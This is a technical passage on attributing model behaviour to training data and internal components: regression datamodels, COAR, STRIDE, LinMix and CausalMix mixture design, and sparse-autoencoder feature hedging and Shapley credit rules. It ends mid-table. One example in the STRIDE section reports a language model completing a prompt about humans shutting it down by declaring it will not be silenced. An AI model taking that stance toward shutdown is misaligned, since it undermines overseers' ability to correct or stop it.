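*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) applied the same idea to parts inside a network. In each trial, its method, COAR (component attribution via regression), ablates a random set of components by setting their weights to zero and records the margin. A trial takes a forward pass instead of a training run, so the researchers could run more trials than there were components and use ordinary least squares with no penalty.

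They tested three image classifiers. In the first two, each unit was a convolutional filter, a small grid of weights that the network slides across an image to detect a pattern. In the third, a vision transformer, each unit was one row of a weight matrix.

| Network | Units | Share ablated | Trials | Mean correlation on new subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 | 0.74 |
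| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 | 0.65 |
| Vision transformer | 82,944 | 5% | 200,000 | highest of five methods |

These correlations are lower than the 0.99 for datamodels, but Shah and colleagues calculated them separately for each image and then averaged them, so differences in difficulty between images do not raise them. A correlation of 0.65 means the coefficients explain about 42 per cent of the variation in an image's margin. The rest comes from interactions and errors in the estimated coefficients.

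For ResNet-50, leave-one-out effects had a correlation of only 0.34 on the same subsets. Each of these subsets lacks 1,136 filters, whereas a leave-one-out effect measures what happens when one filter is removed from an intact network. Two methods based on integrated gradients had low correlations in all three networks. When Shah and colleagues increased the share of filters ablated in ResNet-18 from 10 to 15 per cent without fitting new coefficients, COAR's correlation fell only from 0.74 to 0.68.

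The coefficients also helped Shah and colleagues choose which filters to ablate together. To make ResNet-50 forget the class "chain-link fence", they looked for filters whose coefficients were much higher for pictures of such fences than for others. Ablating eight of them lowered accuracy on the class from 66 to 20 per cent and preserved the network's overall accuracy. They used the same method on a model that misidentifies household objects when the picture contains added misleading text, and raised its average accuracy on such pictures from 51 to 89 per cent. An additive model can evidently find effective groups of parts even if it explains less than half the variation over random ablations.

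### STRIDE

Training a large language model 300,000 times is infeasible. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, June 2026) keeps the regression but replaces retraining with an imitation that takes less compute. The method assigns each training example to a fixed number of randomly chosen subsets. The design matrix $M$ has a row for each subset and a column for each example, with a 1 wherever the example belongs to the subset. In the paper's largest setting, $M$ has 1,000 rows and about 11.4 million columns.

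For every subset $k$, STRIDE learns a "steering operator", a small correction to the outputs of a frozen model. A shared network $B$ reduces the activations $h_x$ at one layer to a short list of numbers, and a matrix $a_k$ turns this list into changes to the logits $o_x$:

$$\tilde o_k(x) = o_x + B(h_x)\,a_k .$$

Training adjusts $B$ and all the matrices together to satisfy three requirements. The correction for a subset should make its texts more probable, it should leave predictions on other texts almost unchanged, and the effects of corrections should be close to additive. To attribute a new output, Dagli and colleagues apply each correction in turn and record how much it lowers the loss. These reductions form a vector $y$, and the lasso solves $y \approx Mw$ for the influence $w_i$ of each training example.

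The introduction to *STRIDE* describes the operators as fitted to the results of retraining, but the method section explains that training them requires no retrained models. The operators learn to improve predictions on a subset's texts, so their responses may not match what would happen if a model had trained with or without those texts. Training also pushes the responses towards additivity, so the good fit of an additive formula is not evidence that the effects of real training data are additive. Dagli and colleagues explicitly assume additivity and warn that it may fail under extreme changes in the data or when a model memorises examples.

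The evidence for sparsity has a similar weakness. For models trained from scratch, the lasso estimated that between 53 and 56 training examples had non-zero influence on the median output. But a lasso fit never needs more non-zero coefficients than there are subsets, so with 1,000 subsets it can set at least 99.99 per cent of 11.4 million coefficients to zero whatever the true influences are.

The fine-tuning results are much less sparse, with median counts of active examples from 16,732 to 80,672. The smallest median is for Alpaca, a set of 51,760 instructions with answers. At that median, $s\log(n/s)$ is about 19,000, but Dagli and colleagues list only 100 subsets for this experiment. That is too few to determine the individual scores well, even if their sums are useful.

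The main test compares STRIDE's predictions with real retraining, using the linear datamodelling score. This is the rank correlation between the effects a method predicts for subsets by adding its attribution scores and the effects that retraining produces. STRIDE scored between 0.158 and 0.179 on four language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, higher than every other method tested. The closest was AirRep, which learns to predict influence from the texts and scored 0.141 to 0.159 on the three smaller models. For the largest model, STRIDE took 9.9 hours, while AirRep would have taken an estimated 116 hours.

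STRIDE was the best method in this comparison and by far the fastest of the accurate ones, but its rank correlation of 0.17 is too low to support claims about individual documents. In one of the paper's examples, a language model completes a sentence about humans trying to shut it down by declaring that it will not be silenced. The training text that STRIDE ranks highest is advice to federal contractors about a government shutdown. This text may have influenced the completion, or it may only share a word with the prompt.

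On fine-tuned models, STRIDE came first on two datasets and behind AirRep on the other two. Training data chosen with STRIDE also gave an average score of 49.65 on 66 language tasks, compared with 42.97 for randomly chosen data. Several other methods did about as well, including a simple comparison of word frequencies (49.47).

### Why additive fits predict random subsets well

Training a network is a complicated process, so it is surprising that a weighted sum can predict the result. Saunshi and colleagues explain this with harmonic analysis, which rewrites the subset function in terms that do not overlap statistically. They rescale each unit's presence to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1:

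$$\phi_i = \frac{z_i - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} .$$

Every subset function is a constant plus multiples of the single $\phi_i$, pairs $\phi_i\phi_j$, and larger products. These terms are uncorrelated when units are included independently, so the variance of the score is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant. With unlimited trials, least squares recovers the constant and the single-unit terms exactly. Its remaining error is the sum of the squared coefficients of all the products.

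For $p = 0.5$, each $\phi$ is 1 when the unit is present and −1 when it is absent, and the three-unit example becomes

$$v = 5.5 + 2.5\phi_a + 1.5\phi_b + \phi_c - 1.5\phi_a\phi_b + \phi_a\phi_c .$$

The squares of the single-unit coefficients sum to 9.5 and those of the pairs to 3.25. Dividing 9.5 by the total, 12.75, gives the $R^2$ of 0.75. The interaction between $a$ and $b$, which was −6 in the multilinear expansion, has a coefficient of −1.5 here. Much of its effect is in the single-unit terms, because those terms average over whether the other unit is present. Regression on random subsets therefore turns part of every interaction into separate effects.

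This does not explain why the products should be small in a real network. For that, Saunshi and colleagues appeal to noise stability. Take a random training set $S$ and make a second one, $S'$, by keeping each example's status (in or out) with probability $\rho$ and drawing it afresh otherwise. Two random halves of a large dataset contain much the same mix of examples, so models trained on them should behave alike even when $\rho$ is small. A product of $k$ units contributes to this similarity only in proportion to $\rho^k$, which is tiny for small $\rho$. If the scores are still similar, the products can't account for much of them. Formally, if $\bar h(\rho)$ is the average of $v(S)v(S')$ divided by the average of $v(S)^2$, then

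$$\text{normalised error} \le \frac{1-\bar h(\rho)}{1-\rho^2} .$$

The same idea lets researchers estimate how well an additive fit would do before fitting it. They measure $\bar h$ at a few values of $\rho$ and work out how much of the total is left for the products. The number of networks this requires depends on the accuracy they want, not on the number of training examples. In a test on 1,000 images, Saunshi and colleagues estimated a normalised error below 0.1 for almost half of them. The fit was worse for images near the boundary between two classes.

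These results are less impressive than they sound, because the normalised error divides by the average squared score, which includes the constant. In the three-unit example, the normalised error is only $3.25/43 = 0.076$, although the fit leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained. The error can be low just because the score hardly depends on the choice of training data. Images near the boundary have an average margin close to zero, so their constant is small and their normalised error is higher, even if the additive fit explains as much of the variance as it does for other images.

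The choice of behaviour score can also make the effects closer to additive. Suppose ten training images support a classification, and the log-odds of the correct class are $2(k-5)$ when $k$ of them are present. Each image adds 2 to the log-odds, so the effects are exactly additive on that scale. Removing one image from the full ten lowers the probability by only 0.0003, so the ten separate effects add up to 0.003, but removing all ten together lowers the probability from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Ilyas and colleagues used margins, which behave more like log-odds than probabilities, and Saunshi and colleagues suggest that this is part of the reason their datamodels worked so well.

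A regression can fit random subsets well and still have a large error for a particular group. With $p = 0.5$, a given group of 20 units is entirely absent from only about one trial in a million, so its joint effect could be enormous without noticeably lowering $R^2$. Saunshi and colleagues prove that the gap between a group's effect and the sum of the separate effects can grow exponentially with the size of the group. The removal tests on CIFAR-10 showed nothing so extreme, so real training sets seem to be closer to additive than the worst case. However, the fine-tuning experiment by Heidari and colleagues showed that they are not always additive, and a later section returns to surrogates that include interactions.

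### How the share of units kept changes the coefficients

Saunshi and colleagues also show that, with independent inclusion and no penalty, the coefficient $\theta_i$ is the average effect of adding unit $i$ to a random subset of the others. When $p = 0.5$, this is the unit's Banzhaf value, one of the rules for sharing credit in a later section. The coefficient depends on $p$ because $p$ determines how many of the other units are usually present. In the three-unit example, the coefficients are $6-2p$, $6-6p$ and $4p$.

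| $p$ | a | b | c | $R^2$ | Predicted loss without a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 0.4 | 0.93 | 11.2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 0.87 | 4.8 |

As $p$ approaches 1, the coefficients approach the leave-one-out effects of 4, 0 and 4. As $p$ approaches 0, they approach the effects of adding each unit alone, which are 6, 6 and 0. A higher $R^2$ does not guarantee a better prediction of the effect of removing units. The fit at $p = 0.9$ has a higher $R^2$ than the fit at $p = 0.5$, but its predicted loss from removing $a$ and $b$ is less than half the true loss of 10.

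Coefficients are even more sensitive to $p$ in larger groups of substitutes. If any one of five near-duplicate documents is enough to raise the score by 1, each has a coefficient of $(1-p)^4$, which is 0.66 when $p$ is 0.1, about 0.06 when $p$ is 0.5, and 0.0001 when $p$ is 0.9.

Ilyas and colleagues describe the same trade-off for images. A typical picture of a plane against a blue sky has so many similar training images that a large random subset always contains enough of them, so the margin barely varies and no single image gets much weight. Smaller subsets sometimes lack most of these images, so the regression spreads weight across the group. Large subsets work better for an unusual picture that depends on two or three training images, because too many other things vary in small ones. For one CIFAR-10 test image, the datamodel fitted to 10 per cent subsets found near-duplicates that the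 one fitted to 50 per cent subsets missed, and for other test images it was the reverse.

COAR keeps 90 or 95 per cent of the components, so its coefficients describe a mostly intact network. They are useful to someone who plans to ablate a few parts, but they reveal little about redundancy. With 5 per cent ablated, any three given filters are all missing in only about 12 of the 100,000 trials. If any one of the three can substitute for the other two, all three get coefficients near zero, because almost every trial keeps at least one of them.

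## When contributors occur together

A regression can separate the effects of two units only if some trials contain one without the other. When units are collinear, they vary together across trials, so few trials contain just one of them. Collinearity is a property of the trials and is easy to confuse with interaction, which is a property of the subset function.

Suppose two units have fixed effects of 3 and 1, so $v = 3a + b$, and every trial includes both or neither. The researcher sees only scores of 4 and 0. Effects of 3 and 1 fit these scores, but so do effects of 4 and 0, or 10 and −6. No number of such trials can separate their effects, even though the units don't interact. Conversely, in the three-unit example, $v = 6(a+b-ab)+4ac$, if the trials cover all eight subsets equally often, each unit's presence is uncorrelated with the others', but the interactions of −6 and +4 remain.

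Adding terms for pairs lets a formula represent interactions, but only different trials can break up collinearity. Collinearity can also hide an interaction, because measuring one requires scores with both units present, each unit alone, and neither. If $a$ and $b$ always occur together, redundant units with $v = 6(a+b-ab)$ and additive units worth 3 each both score 6 when the pair is present and 0 when it is absent.

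### How correlation inflates the error

Partial collinearity is more common than the perfect kind. Take two units whose columns in the design matrix both have variance $s^2$ and have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other. If we subtract each column's average, the matrix of products that least squares has to invert is

$$Z^\top Z = m s^2\begin{pmatrix}1 & \rho\\ \rho & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

where $m$ is the number of trials. The variance of each coefficient is the noise variance $\sigma^2$ times the matching diagonal entry of the inverse:

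$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_i) = \frac{\sigma^2}{m s^2}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The first factor is the variance for uncorrelated units. The second, called the variance inflation factor, appears because the regression can estimate a unit's effect only from the part of its variation that the other unit doesn't share, which is a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the total.

The factor is about 10 at $\rho = 0.95$ and about 50 at $\rho = 0.99$. If each unit is present in half of the trials, a correlation of 0.99 means that exactly one of the two is present in only 5 of every 1,000 trials. The standard errors are then about 7 times larger than for uncorrelated units, and it would take about 50 times as many trials to get the same precision.

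The combined effect of the two units does not have this problem. In units of $\sigma^2/(ms^2)$, the variance of the sum of the coefficients is $2/(1+\rho)$, which is about 1 at $\rho = 0.99$ and 2 for uncorrelated units. The variance of their difference is $2/(1-\rho)$, which is 200 at $\rho = 0.99$. So if one coefficient is too high, the other is too low by nearly the same amount. A regression can predict new trials of the same kind very well even though its separate scores are mostly noise.

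With more than two units, $\rho^2$ becomes the share of one unit's variation that all the others together can predict. This share can be close to 1 even if no two units are strongly correlated.

### Penalties and identical columns

If two columns are identical, the predictions depend only on the sum of their coefficients, so the penalty alone determines how that sum is split between them. The table compares three ways to split a total effect of 4, with every penalty strength set to 1.

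| Coefficients | Ridge penalty | Lasso penalty | Elastic net penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| 3 and 1 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| 2 and 2 | 8 | 4 | 12 |

Ridge splits the effect equally, because the sum of squares $\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2 = \tfrac12(\theta_1+\theta_2)^2 + \tfrac12(\theta_1-\theta_2)^2$ is smallest for a given sum when the two coefficients are equal. The lasso penalty is 4 for every split without a negative coefficient, so it doesn't determine the split, and the answer may depend on something arbitrary, such as the order of the columns. The elastic net also splits the effect equally, because its penalty includes a squared term that is smallest at the equal split.

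When two units have nearly identical columns in a regression, their coefficients don't reliably show how much each unit contributes. Ridge regression would give both units a coefficient of about 2 even if their true effects were 3 and 1. The lasso often keeps one unit and drops the other, and a new set of trials can reverse the choice, so a lasso coefficient of zero doesn't show that a unit has no effect.

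The same problem arises inside a sparse autoencoder. Choosing which latents should be active for a given activation is a regression with the latents' directions as columns. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with 1,024 synthetic directions. When the directions were highly similar (a similarity setting of 0.9), autoencoders that keep only the most active latents left more than 95 per cent of their latents unused at typical settings. An elastic-net penalty that penalises frequently active latents less reduced this to about 41 per cent. Chaudhry and colleagues also warn that the penalty's squared term shrinks activations and groups similar latents together, which can make them harder to interpret.

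### Data mixtures

Collinearity is unavoidable when the units are shares of a training mixture. Developers of a language model divide their text into domains, such as topics or sources, and decide what fraction of the training budget each should get. They can't train the full model on many mixtures, so they train hundreds of small proxy models and fit a regression that predicts performance from the shares. Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026) point out in *LinMix* that this regression is a datamodel whose units are domains.

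The shares sum to one, so each is determined by the others, and none can rise unless another falls. The trials therefore reveal only differences between domains, as with random subsets of a fixed size. Baniecki and colleagues leave out the intercept and shift the coefficients so that they average zero. A negative coefficient then means that a domain is worth less than the average domain, not that it does harm. For example, if there are two domains, and training on each alone would give scores of 10 and 6, their coefficients are +2 and −2.

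The two main earlier methods, RegMix and Olmix, draw the domain shares from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random fractions that sum to one. They centre it on a flattened version of the corpus's natural proportions, in which large domains are less dominant. Raising the distribution's concentration setting keeps the mixtures closer to this centre, while at low values a few domains dominate each mixture. RegMix then fits an ensemble of decision trees, uses it to predict the performance of many candidate mixtures, and averages the best ones. Olmix instead fits an exponential formula and calculates its optimum directly.

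Each domain's share also needs a cap, because giving a small domain a large share would mean repeating its texts many times. Mixtures that exceed a cap must be discarded. This causes little trouble with 24 domains, but with 288, Baniecki and colleagues found that the default settings produced almost no usable mixtures. They had to raise the concentration range from 0.1–10 to 40–4,000, which kept every mixture close to the centre. The resulting models' scores on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, varied only a fifth as much as those of models trained on mixtures from their own sampling method.

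### LinMix

LinMix replaces these draws with vertex sampling. It puts the domains in random order and fills each one to its cap until the budget runs out, so every domain is either at its cap or absent, except at most one that gets the remainder. Runs come in pairs, and the second uses the reverse order, so it starts with the domains the first left out. LinMix then fits one coefficient per domain by least squares. It builds the final mixture by filling the domains the same way, from the highest coefficient down.

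Suppose there are four equally large domains, A to D, each capped at one half. Every run contains two of them, and a run with A and B is matched with a run with C and D. With 60 runs spread evenly over the six possible pairs of domains, 20 contain A but not B and 20 contain B but not A. The average difference between these groups is half the difference between the coefficients of A and B, because a share of 0.5 moves from one domain to the other. If the random error in each run is 0.01, the standard error of the coefficient difference is about 0.006.

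If the shares are instead typically within about 0.02 of 0.25, the correlation between every pair of domains is still −1/3, but each share varies by 0.02 instead of 0.25. The standard error is therefore 12.5 times larger, about 0.079. A true difference of 0.04 would be obvious with vertex sampling but undetectable with the narrower mixtures, which would need 156 times as many runs to reach the same precision.

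Baniecki and colleagues prove that, if effects are additive and caps are equal, no other way of choosing mixtures within the caps gives more information on average. They leave unequal caps, which real corpora have, to future work. Their estimates for real corpora show a smaller advantage than the four-domain example. With 288 domains, the squared error of Dirichlet sampling is about 4 times that of the best capped design, so the standard errors are only about twice as large. With 40 domains, the squared error is about 30 times as large.

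If every document were its own domain and no document could be repeated, vertex sampling would produce random subsets of a fixed size, as in Ilyas and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. Under an additive datamodel, a domain's coefficient reflects the average score of its documents.

### From proxy models to large models

The first experiments used a web corpus of about 200 billion tokens, divided into 24 topics or 288 combinations of topic and format. For each sampling method, Baniecki and colleagues trained 512 proxy models with 30 million parameters each for the 24 topics, and 1,024 with 60 million parameters each for the 288 combinations. With 24 topics, every type of regression predicted HellaSwag results well under both sampling methods. With 288 combinations, no formula they fitted under Dirichlet sampling gave a rank correlation above 0.39 between predicted and actual results. Under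 vertex sampling, the linear formula did about as well as the best nonlinear one, and half of the runs gave a better fit than any Dirichlet run.

These correlations somewhat favour vertex sampling, because each fit was tested on the same kind of mixture it was fitted to. Vertex mixtures differ more from one another, so their results are easier to rank.

The coefficients have to apply to larger models to be useful. A linear fit to 30-million-parameter models ranked the results of models with 60 million and 100 million parameters, trained on the same mixtures, with a correlation of at least 0.95. The fit to Dirichlet runs reached at most 0.42. The first result shows that the ranking is stable over a threefold range of sizes, but the models developers want to train are far larger.

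A more direct test is to train a large model on each recommended mixture. The table shows the percentage accuracy of models with about 1 billion parameters trained on 32 billion tokens. ARC is a set of school science questions, and "Natural" means the corpus's own proportions.

| Mixture | ARC, 24 domains | HellaSwag, 24 domains | ARC, 288 domains | HellaSwag, 288 domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 43.7 | 54.3 | 43.6 | 54.1 |
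| RegMix | 49.6 | 56.3 | 44.9 | 54.7 |
| Olmix | 48.6 | 55.0 | 43.5 | 55.0 |
| LinMix | 51.0 | 56.8 | 51.1 | 61.5 |

With 24 domains, LinMix is only slightly ahead, and RegMix has a slightly lower loss on both benchmarks. LinMix's lead is much larger with 288 domains. On ARC, this is mostly because the other methods got worse, since LinMix barely improved on its 24-domain result. On HellaSwag, the finer division improved LinMix's result by 4.7 percentage points.

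Vertex sampling accounts for only part of the HellaSwag result. When Baniecki and colleagues fitted the linear formula to Dirichlet runs, the resulting mixture reached 59.7 per cent. Of the 6.5-point lead over Olmix, 4.7 points came from changing the formula and the way it chooses a mixture, and only 1.8 from changing the runs. The result also shows that a regression with a weak overall fit can still find good domains.

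For the largest test, they added mathematical text and 15 programming languages to the corpus, for a total of 40 domains, and trained models with about 4 billion parameters on 80 billion tokens. They optimised separate mixtures for HellaSwag, MBPP (short Python programs) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). They also tested the MBPP mixture on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, and the GSM8K mixture on MATH, a harder set of problems.

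| Mixture | HellaSwag | MBPP | HumanEval | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 63.2 | 30.4 | 21.3 | 21.4 | 16.2 |
| RegMix | 65.9 | 30.4 | 21.3 | 13.5 | 12.4 |
| Olmix | 66.7 | 30.2 | 24.4 | 29.4 | 20.2 |
| LinMix | 69.6 | 44.4 | 28.0 | 33.7 | 26.6 |

The gains on HumanEval and MATH matter because neither benchmark was used to choose a mixture. The main weakness is that each large model was trained only once, so we don't know how much the scores would vary between runs. This matters more for the small differences with 24 domains than for the 14-point gap on MBPP. Baniecki and colleagues estimate that training 512 proxies with 30 million parameters each takes about 4 per cent of the GPU time needed to train a 4-billion-parameter model on 120 billion tokens. The 40-domain experiment used larger proxies.

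### Diminishing returns

LinMix's linear formula gives the thousandth recipe the same weight as the first, though the thousandth probably improves a model less. As a result, the method always fills a few domains to their caps. For HellaSwag with 24 domains, it put the whole budget into four topics: health, home and hobbies, food and dining, and adult content. The resulting model scored 54.3 per cent, no better than the natural mixture.

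Baniecki and colleagues respond by keeping the coefficients $\hat\beta_k$ but changing how the final mixture uses them. They choose the shares $\pi_k$ that maximise

$$\sum_k \hat\beta_k\,\frac{\pi_k^{1-r}-1}{1-r},$$

where $r$ sets how quickly returns diminish. At $r = 0$ this is the linear rule. As $r$ approaches 1, each term approaches $\hat\beta_k \ln \pi_k$, and every domain with a positive coefficient gets a share. If two domains have coefficients of 3 and 1 and neither reaches its cap, the linear rule gives the first domain everything, while the logarithmic rule gives them 75 and 25 per cent.

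The logarithmic rule added four more topics to the HellaSwag mixture and raised accuracy to the 56.8 per cent shown in the table above. Without this rule, LinMix would have finished behind both RegMix and Olmix. With 288 domains, the linear rule did slightly better than the logarithmic rule (61.5 against 61.0 per cent), perhaps because filling many small domains to their caps already spreads the budget.

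This answer works in practice, but it assumes diminishing returns instead of measuring them. Vertex sampling tests almost every domain at only two levels, absent and at its cap, and a straight line fits any two points. Suppose a domain's benefit is $2\sqrt{\pi}$ and its cap is 0.25. The measured benefits are 0 and 1, so the linear formula predicts a benefit of 0.25 for a share of 0.0625, but the true benefit is 0.5. So the linear formula's good fit to vertex runs is not evidence of constant returns. The researcher has to choose $r$ in some other way, and the best value depends on the benchmark, the corpus and the training budget.

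### CausalMix

A domain's value can also depend on the quality of the texts in it. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed this for fine-tuning data in *CAUSALMIX*, using five domains: coding, mathematics, general knowledge, safety and following instructions. For each of 512 runs, they drew a pool of candidate examples, measured its difficulty, complexity and writing quality, and assigned a mixture at random. They then fine-tuned a model with 0.5 billion parameters on 100,000 examples from the pool.

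Their regression uses the logarithms of the shares, which builds in diminishing returns from the start. It also lets each domain's effect vary with the properties $X$ of the pool:

$$\text{score} \approx g(X) + \sum_k \theta_k(X)\,\ln \pi_k .$$

The fitting method, double machine learning, first predicts both the score and the log shares from $X$. It then relates the unexplained part of the score to the unexplained part of the log shares. In observational data, this helps to remove confounding, in which $X$ affects both the mixture and the score. Here, the mixtures were random and did not depend on the pool, so there was no such confounding. The random assignment justifies a causal interpretation, and adjusting for $X$ mainly removes variation in the scores that comes from differences between pools.

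CausalMix and LinMix solve different problems. CausalMix draws its mixtures as RegMix does and models an interaction between domains and the pool, while LinMix changes how the mixtures are drawn and assumes that the effects are additive. Neither was tested against the other, and comparing them directly would be hard because one is for fine-tuning and the other for pretraining.

The results for CausalMix are mixed. Tang and colleagues used the fit to choose a mixture of 800,000 examples for a 7-billion-parameter model. The better of their two selection methods averaged 62.28 on the development benchmarks, compared with 60.02 for equal shares and 61.30 for a regression that ignored the pool's properties. But on benchmarks they had set aside, equal shares did better (49.55 against 47.98). The most encouraging result came when they applied the old fit, without any new proxy runs, to a new dataset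 of mathematics and code and a different model with 4 billion parameters. CausalMix scored 66.66 in that test, and equal shares scored 63.80.

### Latents that fire together

Internal features occur together for a different reason. A text about a hospital is usually also about doctors and illness, so the latents for these subjects tend to fire on the same tokens. A researcher could record the latents' activations on a million ordinary texts and regress the behaviour score on those activations. But this would be an observational study, because the texts would determine the activations, not the researcher.

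If the regression contained every relevant feature, correlation between features would only inflate the standard errors, and more text would eventually fix that. Leaving out a relevant feature biases the coefficients of features correlated with it, and more text doesn't remove the bias. Suppose a "doctor" feature raises the behaviour score by 2 per unit, a "hospital" feature has no effect, and their activations have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. If the regression includes only the hospital feature, its expected coefficient is $2 \times 0.9 = 1.8$, however much text is used. No dictionary is known to contain every feature a model uses, so this risk is always present.

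Ablation and steering avoid the bias that correlations across texts can cause, because the researcher changes a latent directly. Latent attribution estimates the effect of such a change, so these correlations don't bias it in the same way. But all three methods assume that the latent is a meaningful unit, and correlations in the autoencoder's training data can undermine that assumption.

### Feature hedging

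Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied what happens when an autoencoder has fewer latents than the model has features. Their simplest case has two features and one latent. Ideally, the latent would represent only the first feature. It does so if the two features are independent, but if they are correlated, it often mixes in some of the second. Chanin and colleagues call this hedging.

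A latent can mix features that occur together because autoencoders are trained to minimise squared reconstruction error. Suppose feature 2 occurs only with feature 1, in 20 per cent of the cases where feature 1 is active, and the latent outputs a fixed vector whenever feature 1 is active. If this vector is feature 1 alone, the squared error is 1 whenever feature 2 is also present, an average of 0.20. Adding 0.2 of feature 2 to the vector lowers the average to $0.8\times0.2^2 + 0.2\times0.8^2 = 0.16$. Training therefore favours the mixed latent, even though it is a worse explanation.

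In general, the amount of feature 2 mixed in depends on how much more often feature 2 occurs with feature 1 than without it, because the autoencoder's constant term can represent the part that is always there.

| Chance of feature 2 with feature 1 | Chance without feature 1 | What the latent mixes in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | nothing |
| 0.2 | 0 | some of feature 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | some of feature 2, unless the sparsity penalty is high |
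| 0.1 | 0.2 | a negative amount of feature 2 |

In the second case, the trained latent contained about a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1. A stronger sparsity penalty did not help there or in the last case, because the mixing does not make the latent fire more often.

To look for hedging in a real model, Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2b, a 2-billion-parameter language model, then added 64 latents and continued training. If the old latents had contained pieces of features that the new ones represented, they should lose those pieces. The old latents lost more than chance would explain. Hedging was much stronger in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer and decreased with width, but it was still present at 65,536 latents, the widest they tested. In one case, a new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of that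 latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links.

A wider dictionary reduces hedging but worsens feature absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent covers. For example, a latent for American cities might not fire on "Detroit" because Detroit has its own latent. An attribution method would then attribute nothing to the general latent on those texts. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two problems by changing the training objective, which improved several quality measures but removed neither problem.

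### Choosing the wrong sparsity

An autoencoder with enough latents can still fail to recover the true features if too few latents can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) created artificial activations from 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder with 50 latents recovered all the features when it was also allowed 11 active latents on average. When it was allowed only 5, every latent became a mixture of features. These mixed latents had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while the true features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. Training therefore leads away from the true features, and in a smaller test it did so even when the autoencoder started from them.

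Allowing 18 active latents also produced mixtures, although many latents remained correct. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso corrected the number of active latents during training, an autoencoder that had started with too many recovered the true features, but one that had started with too few did not fully recover them.

Nobody knows the correct number of active latents per token for a real language model. In autoencoders with 32,768 latents trained on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the latents were best at detecting known concepts when about 200 were active per token. Many publicly available autoencoders have fewer than 100 active per token. This is evidence that they are too sparse, but it is indirect because the best number may depend on the model, the layer and the width of the dictionary.

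Mixing affects attribution scores directly. Suppose a latent's direction is 0.97 of feature 1 plus 0.24 of feature 2, and the behaviour score has a slope of 0 along feature 1 and 4 along feature 2. The slope along the latent is $0.97\times0 + 0.24\times4 = 0.96$. A researcher who labelled the latent after feature 1 would conclude that feature 1 influences the behaviour, but the whole effect comes from feature 2. Ablating the latent would not correct the mistake, because it removes both features. Steering has the same problem, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this helps explain its often disappointing results.

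### Separating or grouping the units

Intervening on units independently is the most reliable way to separate them. Shah and colleagues did this with COAR, which ablated components at random so that their presence was uncorrelated even if they usually acted together. The same approach would work for latents. However, a network with its "hospital" latent ablated and its "doctor" latent fully active may be in a state that ordinary text rarely produces. Independent ablation also can't separate features that share a latent, which requires retraining the autoencoder or comparing results across several dictionaries.

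If the units are slices of training data, intervening means choosing which models to train, so the design of the trials matters most. Researchers can check the design matrix for collinearity before training any models, and replace some of the trials if certain units always appear together. But a better design does not remove interactions, such as the redundancy between two slices of near-duplicate text.

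Scoring correlated units as one group is often better when new trials are impossible or would take too much compute. When two units have a correlation of 0.99, the variance of the estimated difference between their effects is about 200 times that of their estimated joint effect. A group score is also all that a decision requires if the units will be kept or removed together. However, it hides opposing effects, since units worth +5 and −4 get the same total as units worth +1 and 0. It also predicts the effect of changing the whole group in the way the trials did, but is little help in predicting the effect of removing one member.

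## Rules for sharing credit among interacting units

In the three-unit example, $v = 6(a+b-ab)+4ac$, the last term gives $a$ and $c$ a joint effect of 4. We could credit all of it to $a$, because $c$ does nothing without $a$, or all of it to $c$, because $a$ already scores 6 alone and adding $c$ supplies the extra 4. We could also split it equally. We already know all eight values of $v$, and they are consistent with all three answers, so more measurements would not help. Anyone who wants separate shares has to choose a rule for dividing joint effects.

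### Leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf values

The common rules all start from the effect of adding unit $i$ to a subset $S$ that lacks it, $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$. The leave-one-out effect uses a single subset, the one that contains every other unit. The Shapley value (1953) and the Banzhaf value (1964), which both come from game theory, average over all subsets:

$$\phi_i^{\text{Shapley}} = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

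$$\phi_i^{\text{Banzhaf}} = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The Shapley weight is the probability that exactly the units in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. The Banzhaf value weights every subset equally. For unit $a$ in the example, the calculation is:

| Units already present | Effect of adding $a$ | Shapley weight | Banzhaf weight |
|---|---|---|---|
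| none | 6 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| b | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| c | 10 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| b, c | 4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Both averages are 5. The same calculation gives 3 for $b$ and 2 for $c$ under either rule. The rules agree because no term in the expansion of $v$ joins more than two units. The Shapley value divides a term that joins $k$ units into $k$ equal parts, while the Banzhaf value gives each unit a fraction $1/2^{k-1}$ of it. These fractions are the same for one or two units, but not for three. Adding a term $6abc$ raises the total to 16, and each unit gets 2 of the extra 6 under Shapley but only 1.5 under Banzhaf:

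| Rule | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 10 | 6 | 10 | 26 |
| Shapley | 7 | 5 | 4 | 16 |
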